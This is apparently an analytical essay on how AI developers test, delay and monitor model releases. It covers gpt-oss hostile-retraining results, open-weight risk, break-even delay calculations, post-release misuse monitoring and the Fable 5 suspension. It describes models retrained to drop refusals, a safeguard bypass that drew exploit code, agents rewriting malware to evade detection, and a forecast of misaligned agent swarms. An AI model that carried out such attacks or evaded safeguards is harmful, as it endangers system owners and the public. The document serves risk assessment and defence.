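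They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold. For biology, they also compared them with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obscure practical knowledge of biology | 1 point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
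| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower, and below the experts' 54% | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | About 3 points lower | Not compared |
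| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

Retraining helped much more in biology than in hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals didn't improve its results. Most of its failures on those tasks came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. An attacker would find those hard to fix by training on hacking data. But a later open model that is better at long tasks might not have them, even if nobody trained it to hack.

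The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 tries to reach a 75% success rate on the professional challenges. Needing that many tries is an obstacle to attacking a live system, where failures may attract attention, but not to searching a copy of some software for flaws.

The biology results also cast doubt on one safeguard, filtering the training data. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text in several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that reduction. Halving a dataset is much weaker than removing nearly every relevant document, so this result doesn't contradict the better results from stricter filters.

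### How the results entered the decision

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the model up to the High threshold and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model didn't reach High in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. OpenAI also concluded that the release wouldn't significantly advance open models' biology capabilities, and released the model on 5 August 2025.

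Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22, but it could propose only changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI didn't ask it whether publishing the weights was wise. The review still improved the test. For example, METR suggested adding training data on faulty laboratory procedures, and OpenAI did.

thezvi approved of having both an absolute and a relative limit in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, provided that a different answer would really have stopped the release. OpenAI's documents don't show whether it would have.

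### Objections to the comparison

OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models for harmful use, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk, because retrained rivals would have come closer to gpt-oss or overtaken it. It also means that the absolute risk from open models already in circulation may have been higher than their scores suggest.

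A more serious problem is that gpt-oss might have failed the relative test if OpenAI had been ready to release it a month earlier. SecureBio, which ran the outside biology tests, compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1 and found gpt-oss somewhat better. OpenAI based its conclusion that gpt-oss wouldn't advance the field significantly on Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out while it was still testing. The Qwen model appeared only 11 days before gpt-oss.

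A relative limit can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Suppose the danger threshold is 60 points, the best open model scores 45, and each developer considers a 3-point improvement insignificant. After five releases, each scoring 3 points higher than the last, an open model reaches the threshold. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this and want developers to consider absolute risk too.

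Open models have since improved quickly. Less than nine months after gpt-oss, Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on Epoch AI's general capability index, compared with 141 for gpt-oss and 147 for o3, the closed model OpenAI had used as a reference. The margins of error overlap, and a general index doesn't measure skill with weapons. Still, a developer that compared its new model only with the best open one would by then have been using a baseline about as capable as o3.

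The absolute finding depends on where OpenAI put its High threshold, and outsiders can't check that. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but didn't disclose them. METR pointed out that o3 was already close to High, having beaten the expert baseline on every biology test of the four except the one on errors in published laboratory procedures. A large part of the case for gpt-oss therefore rested on its weakness in that one skill.

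The retraining may also have been weaker than an attacker's. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and they didn't try retraining on the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. The threat model also left out richer groups. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result, which others could misuse.

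### Releases without published tests

DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025 and claimed that it nearly matched the best American models. Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety testing in the model's documentation, though DeepSeek may have tested the model and kept the results private. Transformer also thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be truly dangerous, but a developer that doesn't test its models can't tell when one of them is.

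Casper and colleagues identified gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing, before release, whether the model could be retrained to cause harm. Their paper was published in August 2026 but mostly describes models from 2025, so it doesn't show what developers did with each 2026 model.

Practice may be starting to change in China. In November 2026, Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI published their joint framework (Tse and colleagues), which calls worst-case testing under hostile retraining a necessary step. An outsider assessing a particular model, such as GLM-5.3 or Moonshot's Kimi K3, should look for its test results: scores for a version without refusals, scores after harmful retraining, the budget for that retraining, and the threshold that would have stopped the release.

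Testing a model after its weights are published can still find dangers, but the developer can do much less about them. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Browser makers can respond by shipping fixes faster, but Z.AI can't remove the ability from copies people already have. At that price, a developer could afford to run a similar test before publishing.

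### The case for publishing weights

Open models have large benefits, including some for safety. Researchers who study how a model works internally often need its weights, and outsiders can check a developer's claims without asking permission. Hospitals and other organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Smaller companies can build on a strong model without depending on a few suppliers, and speakers of less common languages can adapt it themselves.

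Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open models instead. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, though they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" from them.

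Supporters also argue that earlier fears were exaggerated. Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, a newsletter post from the time of that release, says the marginal risks of open text models proved less extreme than many had expected, though it considers models that handle images and other media far riskier. The absence of known disasters is some evidence for this view, especially for the weaker models of 2025. But, as with GPT-2, the developer can't see most of what people do with their own copies. Anthropic could discover that people had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development, and ban their accounts, because the requests went through its own systems.

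Much of the disagreement is about what happens after a mistake. A developer that wrongly keeps a model closed can publish it next month, having lost a month of benefits, but wrongly publishing a model can't be reversed. This difference hardly matters for a model that stays well below every threshold even after hostile retraining, and the benefits are a good reason to publish it. But if a model is near a threshold and a test is inconclusive, the developer should wait, even if it would accept the same result for a hosted model.

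### How long a restriction on a closed model lasts

Holding back a closed model also achieves less once a comparable open model is available, because attackers can use that instead. Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In October, it put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model.

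OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks on 1 September 2026. If open models lag by four months, one would match Astra around the start of January 2027. The cyber estimate puts the date in March or early April, and is the better guide because it measures the relevant skill. Both dates are rough, because an average lag is a poor predictor of when one particular ability will arrive.

The real gap may be longer. The forum post *how far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because the outside companies that run open models for private tests run them badly. If the full correction applied to Epoch AI's general estimate of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months.

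How much those months help depends on the harm. A software patch made during a delay like the one for Mythos will still protect its users after open models catch up. Preparing hospitals and vaccine makers for a new biological threat would take much longer than four or even eight months. A company that restricts a closed model over biological risk should therefore plan for open models to reach the same capability, and use the delay to test the open models already available.

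## Weighing the speed of research against the severity of harm

A developer that delays a model's release to test it for longer accepts a definite loss, such as six weeks of sales, to avoid a harm that might never have happened. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, and on how much of it the extra testing would prevent.

### What delay costs, and who pays

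A developer that delays loses revenue and some of its lead. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run "substantial". According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, his reason is that American companies seldom lead one another by more than a few months, or Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But because other research continues, the postponement sets progress back by less than six weeks. Lifland estimated the delay to dangerous capabilities at two or three days.

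Holding back a finished model costs more, because customers would already pay for it. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. In a reply to a critic, reprinted by thezvi, Amodei says that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", and that Anthropic probably gave up a large part of a several-month lead.

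Precautions also slow the research that continues. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds 20% to the computing needed to run it. A job that would take five weeks therefore takes six if all of it is monitored and the company has no spare chips. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's tighter security in August also caused significant costs and delays to its research, and many jobs stayed paused until engineers had upgraded the environments they ran in.

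Apart from Lifland's estimate, these figures come from the companies themselves, and none is in dollars. A company that wants credit for restraint has a reason to exaggerate its sacrifice, and outsiders can't see the sales forecasts or computing budgets they would need to check its claims.

A delay also harms other people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A six-week delay to a model won't usually delay a cure by six weeks, since laboratory work and clinical trials take years and the model may not be what holds them up. The harm is more immediate for people who defend computer systems, because flaws they could have found with the model stay open while they wait. Anthropic reduced this harm by giving defenders early access to Mythos, so those who had to wait were mostly ordinary customers.

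Restrictions can hinder researchers more than a delay would, because a crude filter keeps getting in biologists' way for as long as the model is in use. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's biology filters block a significant number of harmless requests, despite months of work to improve them, and says competitors use this to win customers. A developer choosing between launching now with a crude filter and waiting six weeks for a better one should consider how much each option would slow research.

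### A break-even calculation

A simple model can show roughly when a delay is worth its cost. Delay pays if

p × d × L × s > C

where p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, d is the chance that the extra testing finds it in a form the developer can fix, and L is the loss if nobody finds it before release. The share of that loss that the developer can't prevent or repair later is s, and C is the cost of the delay.

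In a hypothetical example, a model has a 2% chance of having a flaw, and testing has a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. Testing delays release by six weeks and costs $20 million a week, or $120 million in total. The chance that testing finds a flaw is 1% (2% × 50%), so the delay is worthwhile if 1% of the irreversible loss is more than $120 million. If none of the harm can be undone, the total loss would have to exceed $12 billion. If the developer could undo 80% of the harm, for example by withdrawing the model quickly, the total loss would have to exceed $60 billion.

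Some of the harm might happen even without the release, because attackers could use another model. Multiplying the left side by m, the share of the loss that the release adds, limits the calculation to marginal risk.

| Harm that can be undone | Share of the loss the release adds | Six weeks pay if the loss exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | All | $12 billion |
| 80% | All | $60 billion |
| None | Half | $24 billion |
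| 80% | Half | $120 billion |

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. With these inputs, the delay would be worthwhile in all four cases if the flaw could lead to damage on that scale.

People will rarely agree on the chance of a flaw, so it can help to calculate how high that chance must be to justify testing. If a flaw would cause an irreversible loss of $200 billion, six weeks of testing is worth the cost when the chance of a flaw is above 0.12%, or about one in 830. Experts whose estimates range from 1% to 20% may still be able to agree that the chance is higher than that.

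The calculation also shows how long to test. Suppose each week of testing costs $20 million and finds 11% of the remaining flaws, or about 50% of the original flaws in six weeks. If the irreversible loss is $12 billion, the first week prevents an expected $26 million of harm, but the fourth prevents less than $19 million. The developer should therefore stop after three weeks, even though six would roughly break even overall. If the loss is five times as large, at $60 billion, each week is worth paying for through the 17th, so testing should last almost six times as long.

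Everyday abuse can justify a delay too, although each case does less damage, because the flaws are common and easy to find. If an image feature has a 50% chance of undressing people on request and a one-day test would catch that 95% of the time, the test pays if the irreversible harm is worth more than about $6 million. That assumes the test holds up the whole product for a day, at the same $20 million a week. A test that runs while engineers finish other work costs far less. (Putting a price on a victim's humiliation is another matter.)

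### Where the calculation fails

The result depends heavily on an unknown probability. If the chance of a flaw could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the break-even loss in the first case ranges from $240 billion down to $2.4 billion. People can therefore justify the decision they already favor by choosing a low probability to support launching or a high one to support waiting. The developer should publish the range and say which values would reverse the decision.

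The break-even calculation works poorly for extreme losses. At $10 million a life, the lives of 8 billion people come to $80,000 trillion, so even a one-in-100-million chance of losing them would justify a six-week delay. The same reasoning would justify another six weeks after that, and the developer would never release anything. Nobody can estimate a chance that small. For catastrophes, it makes more sense to set a limit on acceptable risk in advance, as Campos and colleagues propose, and to use the break-even calculation for smaller losses.

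The cost of delay and the harm from misuse also fall on different people. A developer pays for every week of delay but might pay only a small part of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers. If it expected to pay 5% of the damage, a six-week delay would make commercial sense only for harm above $240 billion, while the public would want the delay for harm above $12 billion. This gap is a good reason not to leave the decision to the company, even if its staff are honest.

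A complete calculation would also count what users lose during the delay and any harm that occurs because defenders lack the model. If users miss out on benefits worth another $30 million a week, the delay costs $300 million and the break-even loss rises to $30 billion. But this calculation can't be used to decide whether a cancer patient should wait so that a stranger is less likely to be attacked. Somebody has to make that judgement openly rather than hide it in the choice of C.

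### Matching the test to the change

Even with rough inputs, the calculation supports spending little time testing changes that are unlikely to do much harm or are easy to reverse, and much more time testing new abilities and irreversible releases. The times in this scheme are rough suggestions and assume the developer already has its tests ready.

| Change | Can the developer undo it? | Testing before launch | Time |
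| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fix or small update | Yes, within hours | Automated capability tests and known jailbreaks | Hours |
| New version of a filter | Yes, though harmful answers may already be out | The same, plus a large sample of ordinary requests and some red-teaming | Days |
| New tool or product feature | The feature, but not the harm already done | A new threat model and a feature review | One or two weeks |
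| Model with greater abilities | Access, but not what users have already learned from it | Full capability and safeguard evaluations, with outside testers | Several weeks |
| Publication of the weights | No | Full evaluation, including harmful retraining | No fixed limit |

The light checks need a rule for when to move to heavier ones, such as after an unexpected rise in a score. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides when automated results justify deeper tests.

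OpenAI's framework covers small updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases" in capability. A developer can't detect an unexpected increase without testing for it, so every update needs at least a quick test. OpenAI also says that if a model is below the High threshold, smaller or further-trained versions made from it will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. This is reasonable for smaller versions, but further training on security work is itself a reason to suspect such an increase.

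Small changes can also add up, as they do when each new open model is compared only with the one before. The developer should therefore compare each update with the last version that had a full evaluation. If a rise of 3 points triggers a new full evaluation, two updates that each add 2 points would trigger one.

### Doing the same tests in less time

Much of the delay before a launch comes from waiting for something that could have been ready earlier. In another invented example, automated tests take one week, expert red-teaming three, safeguard testing three, outside evaluation four, and repairs and retesting two. These steps take 13 weeks if done one after another.

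The red team and the outside evaluators could start as soon as the automated tests finish. The safeguard testers could start a week later, once the red team's first findings show them where to look. All three groups would finish by the end of week five, and repairs would end in week seven. At $20 million a week, the six weeks saved are worth $120 million, which would pay for many extra testers.

The plan works only if the model stays mostly the same while people test it. If engineers retrain it in week four, three groups may have to repeat their work. The developer should agree on a date after which it will make only repairs, and keep two weeks free to deal with whatever testers find.

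Safeguards can take longer to build than the tests take to run, so OpenAI starts work on them when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before the formal finding. It also expects to reuse many safeguards, so most launches should need few new ones. Testers still have to attack the reused safeguards on the new model, because a safeguard failure can do more damage when the model is stronger.

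A company can shorten its testing period by preparing better or by running fewer tests, and an outsider can't tell which it did from the launch date alone. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted recent reports that the company had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. A company that had only become more efficient could show that it still used as many tester-days and as many distinct methods of attack.

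### The dispute over slowing down

Amodei now favors a slower pace. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on safety. He thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because people could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then. In the break-even calculation, d was close to zero at that time.

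NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he identifies four uses for the time: fixing operational weaknesses such as poor monitoring, doing alignment research, studying what happens inside models, and improving testing. Fixing operational weaknesses and improving testing would do the most to prevent misuse. His argument is strongest where a developer can name the work and show that it takes longer than the current schedule allows. It is weaker as a case for slowing down in general, since a company could spend the extra months making its products cheaper.

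Amodei's most alarming forecast is less well supported. He worries that within six to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He bases this on the Hugging Face attack and the speed of progress, and gives no probability. The forecast is about malfunction, but a criminal who controlled such a swarm could do the same damage.

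Amodei doesn't want to stop AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Johnson reported that he prefers blocking models that lack matching safeguards to limiting computing power, because blocking gives developers an incentive to build safer technology. This preference fits the break-even approach, because a cap on computing slows harmless models as much as dangerous ones, while a developer can end a block by fixing the problem.

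Critics doubt that Anthropic's own pauses are what they seem. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company can audit the dates. *We Must Pace the Frontier* relies on evaluators who work inside the company to verify such commitments, but thezvi thinks AI companies have not given these evaluators the full employee-like access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The critics are right to doubt a pause until an outsider can confirm when it began and what stopped.

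They also suspect self-interest. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a short blog post, says an industry-wide pause would be convenient for a company taking in billions of dollars, because its revenue would continue. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay. Tech Trenches, which put the rise at about 7% that morning, admits that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the price is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay.

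A delay can be a good idea even if it serves the company's own interests. If the six weeks cost Anthropic very little, they are easier to justify, because C is small. But they are then weaker evidence of whether the company would accept an expensive delay. The four months that Mythos spent with a limited set of partners are better evidence, since Anthropic had a finished product it could have sold.

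Tech Trenches raises another objection to making these practices law. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government testing, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days more easily than one still trying to reach the frontier. Any rule with a fixed compliance cost has this drawback. Regulators could reduce it by scaling the tests to a model's capabilities and by sharing test materials with smaller developers.

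Other opponents think the danger is exaggerated. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives", and the investor David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said the warnings were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News. Sacks accepts that some caution is warranted but wants AI companies to manage the risks themselves.

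Past alarms give them some support. OpenAI worried about GPT-2 in 2019, and the model now looks harmless. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that opposes a global pause, notes that three years after the 2023 open letter, humanity has survived and US unemployment is 4.3%. Forecasters who expected a quick disaster were wrong. But if each release had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, there would be about an 82% chance that ten releases caused none, so a few quiet years can't rule out a risk of that size.

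Huang's remark is also about extinction, but the case for testing doesn't depend on that risk. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software can do billions of dollars of damage without threatening human survival. Sacks prefers to leave the risk to companies, but the cost to a company differs from the cost to the public. A company that expects to pay for 5% of the damage will stop testing too early, even if it estimates the danger correctly.

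Some critics think the restraint is far too weak. thezvi calls even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate" and doubts that required tests and audits would be effective, since a company could follow the rules on paper and ignore their purpose. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, because controlling only its deployment won't prevent a catastrophe.

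Both are mainly concerned with losing control of AI, but part of Amadori's argument applies to misuse. Controls on deployment don't stop a thief, who can take a model that was never released. But most other misuse needs access that the developer grants, so restricting release can prevent a lot of it. The best way to address thezvi's objection is to check what happens after a failed test. If a company can fail one and still launch on the planned date, with no new safeguards and no explanation, the test had no effect on the release.

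### If a rival will release anyway

The most common commercial argument against delay is that someone else will soon release a similar model, so waiting loses sales without preventing any harm. In the calculation, this means claiming that m is close to zero.

A rival's release can sometimes reduce the harm that a delay would prevent. Suppose a flaw would cause harm at a steady rate for 12 months before anyone fixed it, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model after four. The first developer's release then adds only the first four months of harm, or a third of the total, so the loss at which delaying breaks even rises from $12 billion to $36 billion. Many severe harms would still justify the delay.

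For m to be near zero, the rival's model must be about as capable, no better protected, available to the same attackers and released at about the same time. A rival product offered only to vetted customers is little use to a criminal. Even if both models are public and similarly protected, an attacker has two chances to get past the filters.

The argument also fails when every developer uses it. If two companies hold equally dangerous models, each can reason that its own release adds no harm because the other will release anyway. Both then release, and the harm occurs. A developer should therefore count the total harm that would result if it and all its rivals reasoned this way.

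According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic argued in June that a company that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims. It therefore proposed that well-resourced companies in several countries begin a pause together, with verification. The Internet Governance Project doubts that this could work, because governments that believed AI gave them a military or business advantage would have a strong incentive to cheat, and nobody could force a large state to comply.

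These objections apply to slowing the whole field. A company acting alone can still use a delay for a specific purpose, as when Anthropic gave software companies time to fix flaws before Mythos became widely available. Anthropic needed a lead of several months to do this, but it didn't need anyone else's agreement.

The same distinction applies to the argument that delay would let China overtake the United States. If American companies are six to 12 months ahead, a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of their lead, even if they make no progress in the meantime. A series of such delays could use up the whole lead, so the argument carries some weight against repeated long pauses, but very little against a two-week repair to a broken filter.

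In Part 2 of his essay, Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, but that staying ahead also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that his strategy of raising rivals' standards still works to some extent for a company that is behind. This weakens any claim that a company must release quickly to keep its influence over safety.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

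Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The last condition is weak because the least careful developer sets the standard. If a rival blocked 40% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle reduce its own blocking from 95% to 45% and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk ought to prevent that, but OpenAI itself assesses the risk. Public acknowledgement is the most useful condition for outsiders, who can look for the notice and ask for the evidence.

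Rivals' releases can also affect OpenAI's decisions without notice. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the framework doesn't apply the three conditions to that step. An outsider should ask how much the baseline affected the decision.

A better feature of the framework is that its High threshold for biology measures a model's help to a novice against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. A rival's new model doesn't change that baseline, so it can't make a dangerous model count as safe. It can only affect which safeguards OpenAI then requires. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the clause may not last.

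Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering, lists this among his complaints. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

Flexibility has some value, since a rigid promise could force a company to stop over a badly designed test. But outsiders can't check whether a company has followed a general intention to be careful, as they can with a promise to pause. Anthropic has still delayed models since the change, but under the new policy each delay is a choice by the company's leaders, who also know what it will cost.

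A developer that relies on a rival's release should have to show its evidence. The decision record should list the rival's model, the date the public got access to it, its results on the same capability and safeguard tests, and an estimate of how much harm the developer's own release would add. If the rival's model isn't out yet, the developer can't run those tests and should set m at 1.

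## After release: monitoring, retesting and withdrawal

Once people use the model, the developer can start checking its forecast of how much harm the release will add. Red-teamers try only the attacks they think of during their contract, while attackers bring their own tools, combine the model with stolen data and other models, and may keep going for months. Ordinary users' requests also show how often the filters block legitimate work.

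### How monitoring feeds back into tests

Classifiers monitor requests and answers during a conversation and can block them immediately. Slower analysis looks for patterns across many sessions, such as a customer asking about a different part of the same attack each day.

The slower analysis needs stored conversations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days, a policy that carries "real costs" with customers. Thirty days would cover a two-week attack but only part of a three-month one, unless the developer keeps suspicious conversations for longer.

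User reports reveal harm that happens outside the developer's product. Victims of scams or fake nudes are often not the developer's customers, so the reporting form has to accept complaints from people without an account.

When investigators ban an account, they should work out what the person was trying to do, which steps the model helped with, and how long the activity went unnoticed. They can then add any missing steps to the threat model and turn the person's requests into a test. The repaired safeguards should pass this test. The old ones should fail it, because if they pass, the test doesn't reproduce whatever made the abuse work.

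Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they get AI to coordinate the steps of an attack, and no longer in technical skill. Anthropic updated its classifiers and its detection of risky behaviour to reflect this.

Reviewing banned accounts doesn't reveal the abuse that monitoring missed, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of sessions that it did not flag. Suppose a product has 5 million sessions a week, and reviewers find two cases of abuse in a random sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions. The best estimate is that monitoring missed about 1,000 cases that week, though the true number could be from about 120 to 3,600. If monitoring caught 300 cases, its detection rate was probably around 23%, but could have been as low as 8% or as high as 71%.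 A larger sample would narrow the range. This method suits everyday abuse but not severe misuse, which is too rare to turn up in a random sample.

### Predicted and observed misuse

Early evidence about real misuse came mostly from the news. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 191 cases reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. Most of the misuse relied on easily available features and required little technical skill. The most common tactic was impersonating a real person. In one case, scammers on a video call posed as several colleagues of a finance worker and got the worker to transfer $25 million.

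About 27% of the reported cases were attempts to influence public opinion, 21% to make money from products or services, and 18% to defraud people. Cyberattacks accounted for about 1%. Marchal and colleagues contrasted these findings with the widespread concern about sophisticated misuse by states.

Later events justified that concern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation that used the company's coding tool, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. In November, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out attacks autonomously.

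Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that this way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, but AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations.

These cases suggest changes to the tests. One Russian-speaking espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rewrite the malware until they no longer detected it. A test that ends when the model breaks into a system would miss the model's ability to keep an operation going after defenders respond. Anthropic argues that faster and broader operations at every stage of an attack are a greater danger than the mass production of exploits, which many commentators worry about.

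The cases also suggest that account bans delay attackers less than is commonly assumed. Many attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them to blend in with the owners' traffic. An attacker with a stock of stolen keys may lose only seconds to each ban, so a developer that uses Clymer and colleagues' time penalty for bans should set it low enough to reflect this.

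Limiting a model to vetted users has a similar weakness. Anthropic saw groups trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. A developer that limits access to vetted users should still test what happens when somebody steals one of their logins.

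### What threat reports leave out

The shift from faked voices to automated hacking is not a measured trend. Journalists learn of deepfakes because the public sees them, while a company that runs a model can see requests for hacking help that never reach the news. Claude also produces mainly text and code, so Anthropic would see few faked videos even if they were becoming more common. Anthropic's reports are easier to compare with one another, but they too describe selected cases.

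Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They are good evidence of what attackers can do, but not of how often they do it. To judge the monitoring, an outsider would also need to know how many accounts Anthropic investigated, what share of its bans were mistakes, and how long it usually took to ban someone after their first harmful request. In one case, attackers used a stolen key for about three weeks. In another, attackers went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a daily review of alerts would have come too late.

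The company also judges for itself how much its model helped the people who misused it, and it can't see what they did with other models, including open models on their own machines. Other developers may see a different mix of misuse, since attackers choose tools that suit their task.

Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models in the September cases, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. This is mildly encouraging about the models' safeguards. But Fable 5 had been generally available for only about two months of the period, and the monitoring may have missed some misuse.

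### Why risk can grow while the model stays the same

A model's risk depends partly on what people have learned to do with it. In September, Anthropic noted that anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the automation behind the 2025 espionage campaign. People can use that software to do more harm with a model released before it existed, even though the model's parameters are the same.

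Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a month to misuse a model, and 2% succeed. If somebody publishes an easy method, attempts might rise to 5,000 and the success rate to 6%. Successes would then rise from 20 a month to 300, a fifteenfold increase.

The risk can also fall. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a model that can find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The model would have given attackers a large advantage if it had found the flaw before anyone else, but it would add nothing today because every security scanner can already detect it.

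A model's marginal risk can also rise when alternatives disappear. If a rival withdraws a dangerous model or repairs its safeguards, attackers may move to the next best one, raising that model's marginal risk even though its developer has changed nothing.

### What should trigger a new test

The developer should decide before launch which events require a new test, and who has to start it.

| Event | What may have changed | What to test |
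| --- | --- | --- |
| A new tool or connection, such as email or a web browser | The model can carry out steps it could previously only describe | Dangerous tasks with the tool switched on, and harmful instructions hidden in files or web pages |
| Further training, including by customers | Skills may have grown and refusals weakened | Capability tests and known jailbreaks |
| Wider access | New kinds of attacker and many more attempts | The threat model, account checks, and whether staff can handle the alerts |
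| A newly found way past the safeguards | Earlier safeguard results are out of date | The same method on harder tasks, on every product with the same safeguard |
| A rise in reported abuse | A method may be spreading | The reported cases, with variations |
| Better attack software or prompting methods | The same model can do more | Capability tests with the new methods |

If a product usually gets 40 abuse reports a week, chance alone will rarely push the number above about 53, so 60 reports should trigger a test. If the number of users has also grown by half, the rate per user hasn't changed and the safeguards may be working as before, but there are still 20 more reports a week to deal with. For severe misuse, one credible report is enough to trigger a test.

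Bypasses turn up constantly, so developers need a way to rank them. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a scale from 0 to 4 based on how much the bypass adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. Reviewers may raise the resulting score but not lower it. If the bypass adds nothing to existing tools, the score is 0 and the assessment ends.

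That last rule could end an investigation too early. A researcher might demonstrate a bypass on an easy task that any model can do, even though the same method would work on a hard one. I would want testers to try every new bypass on a few tasks that weaker models fail before giving it a 0.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

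On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

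The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

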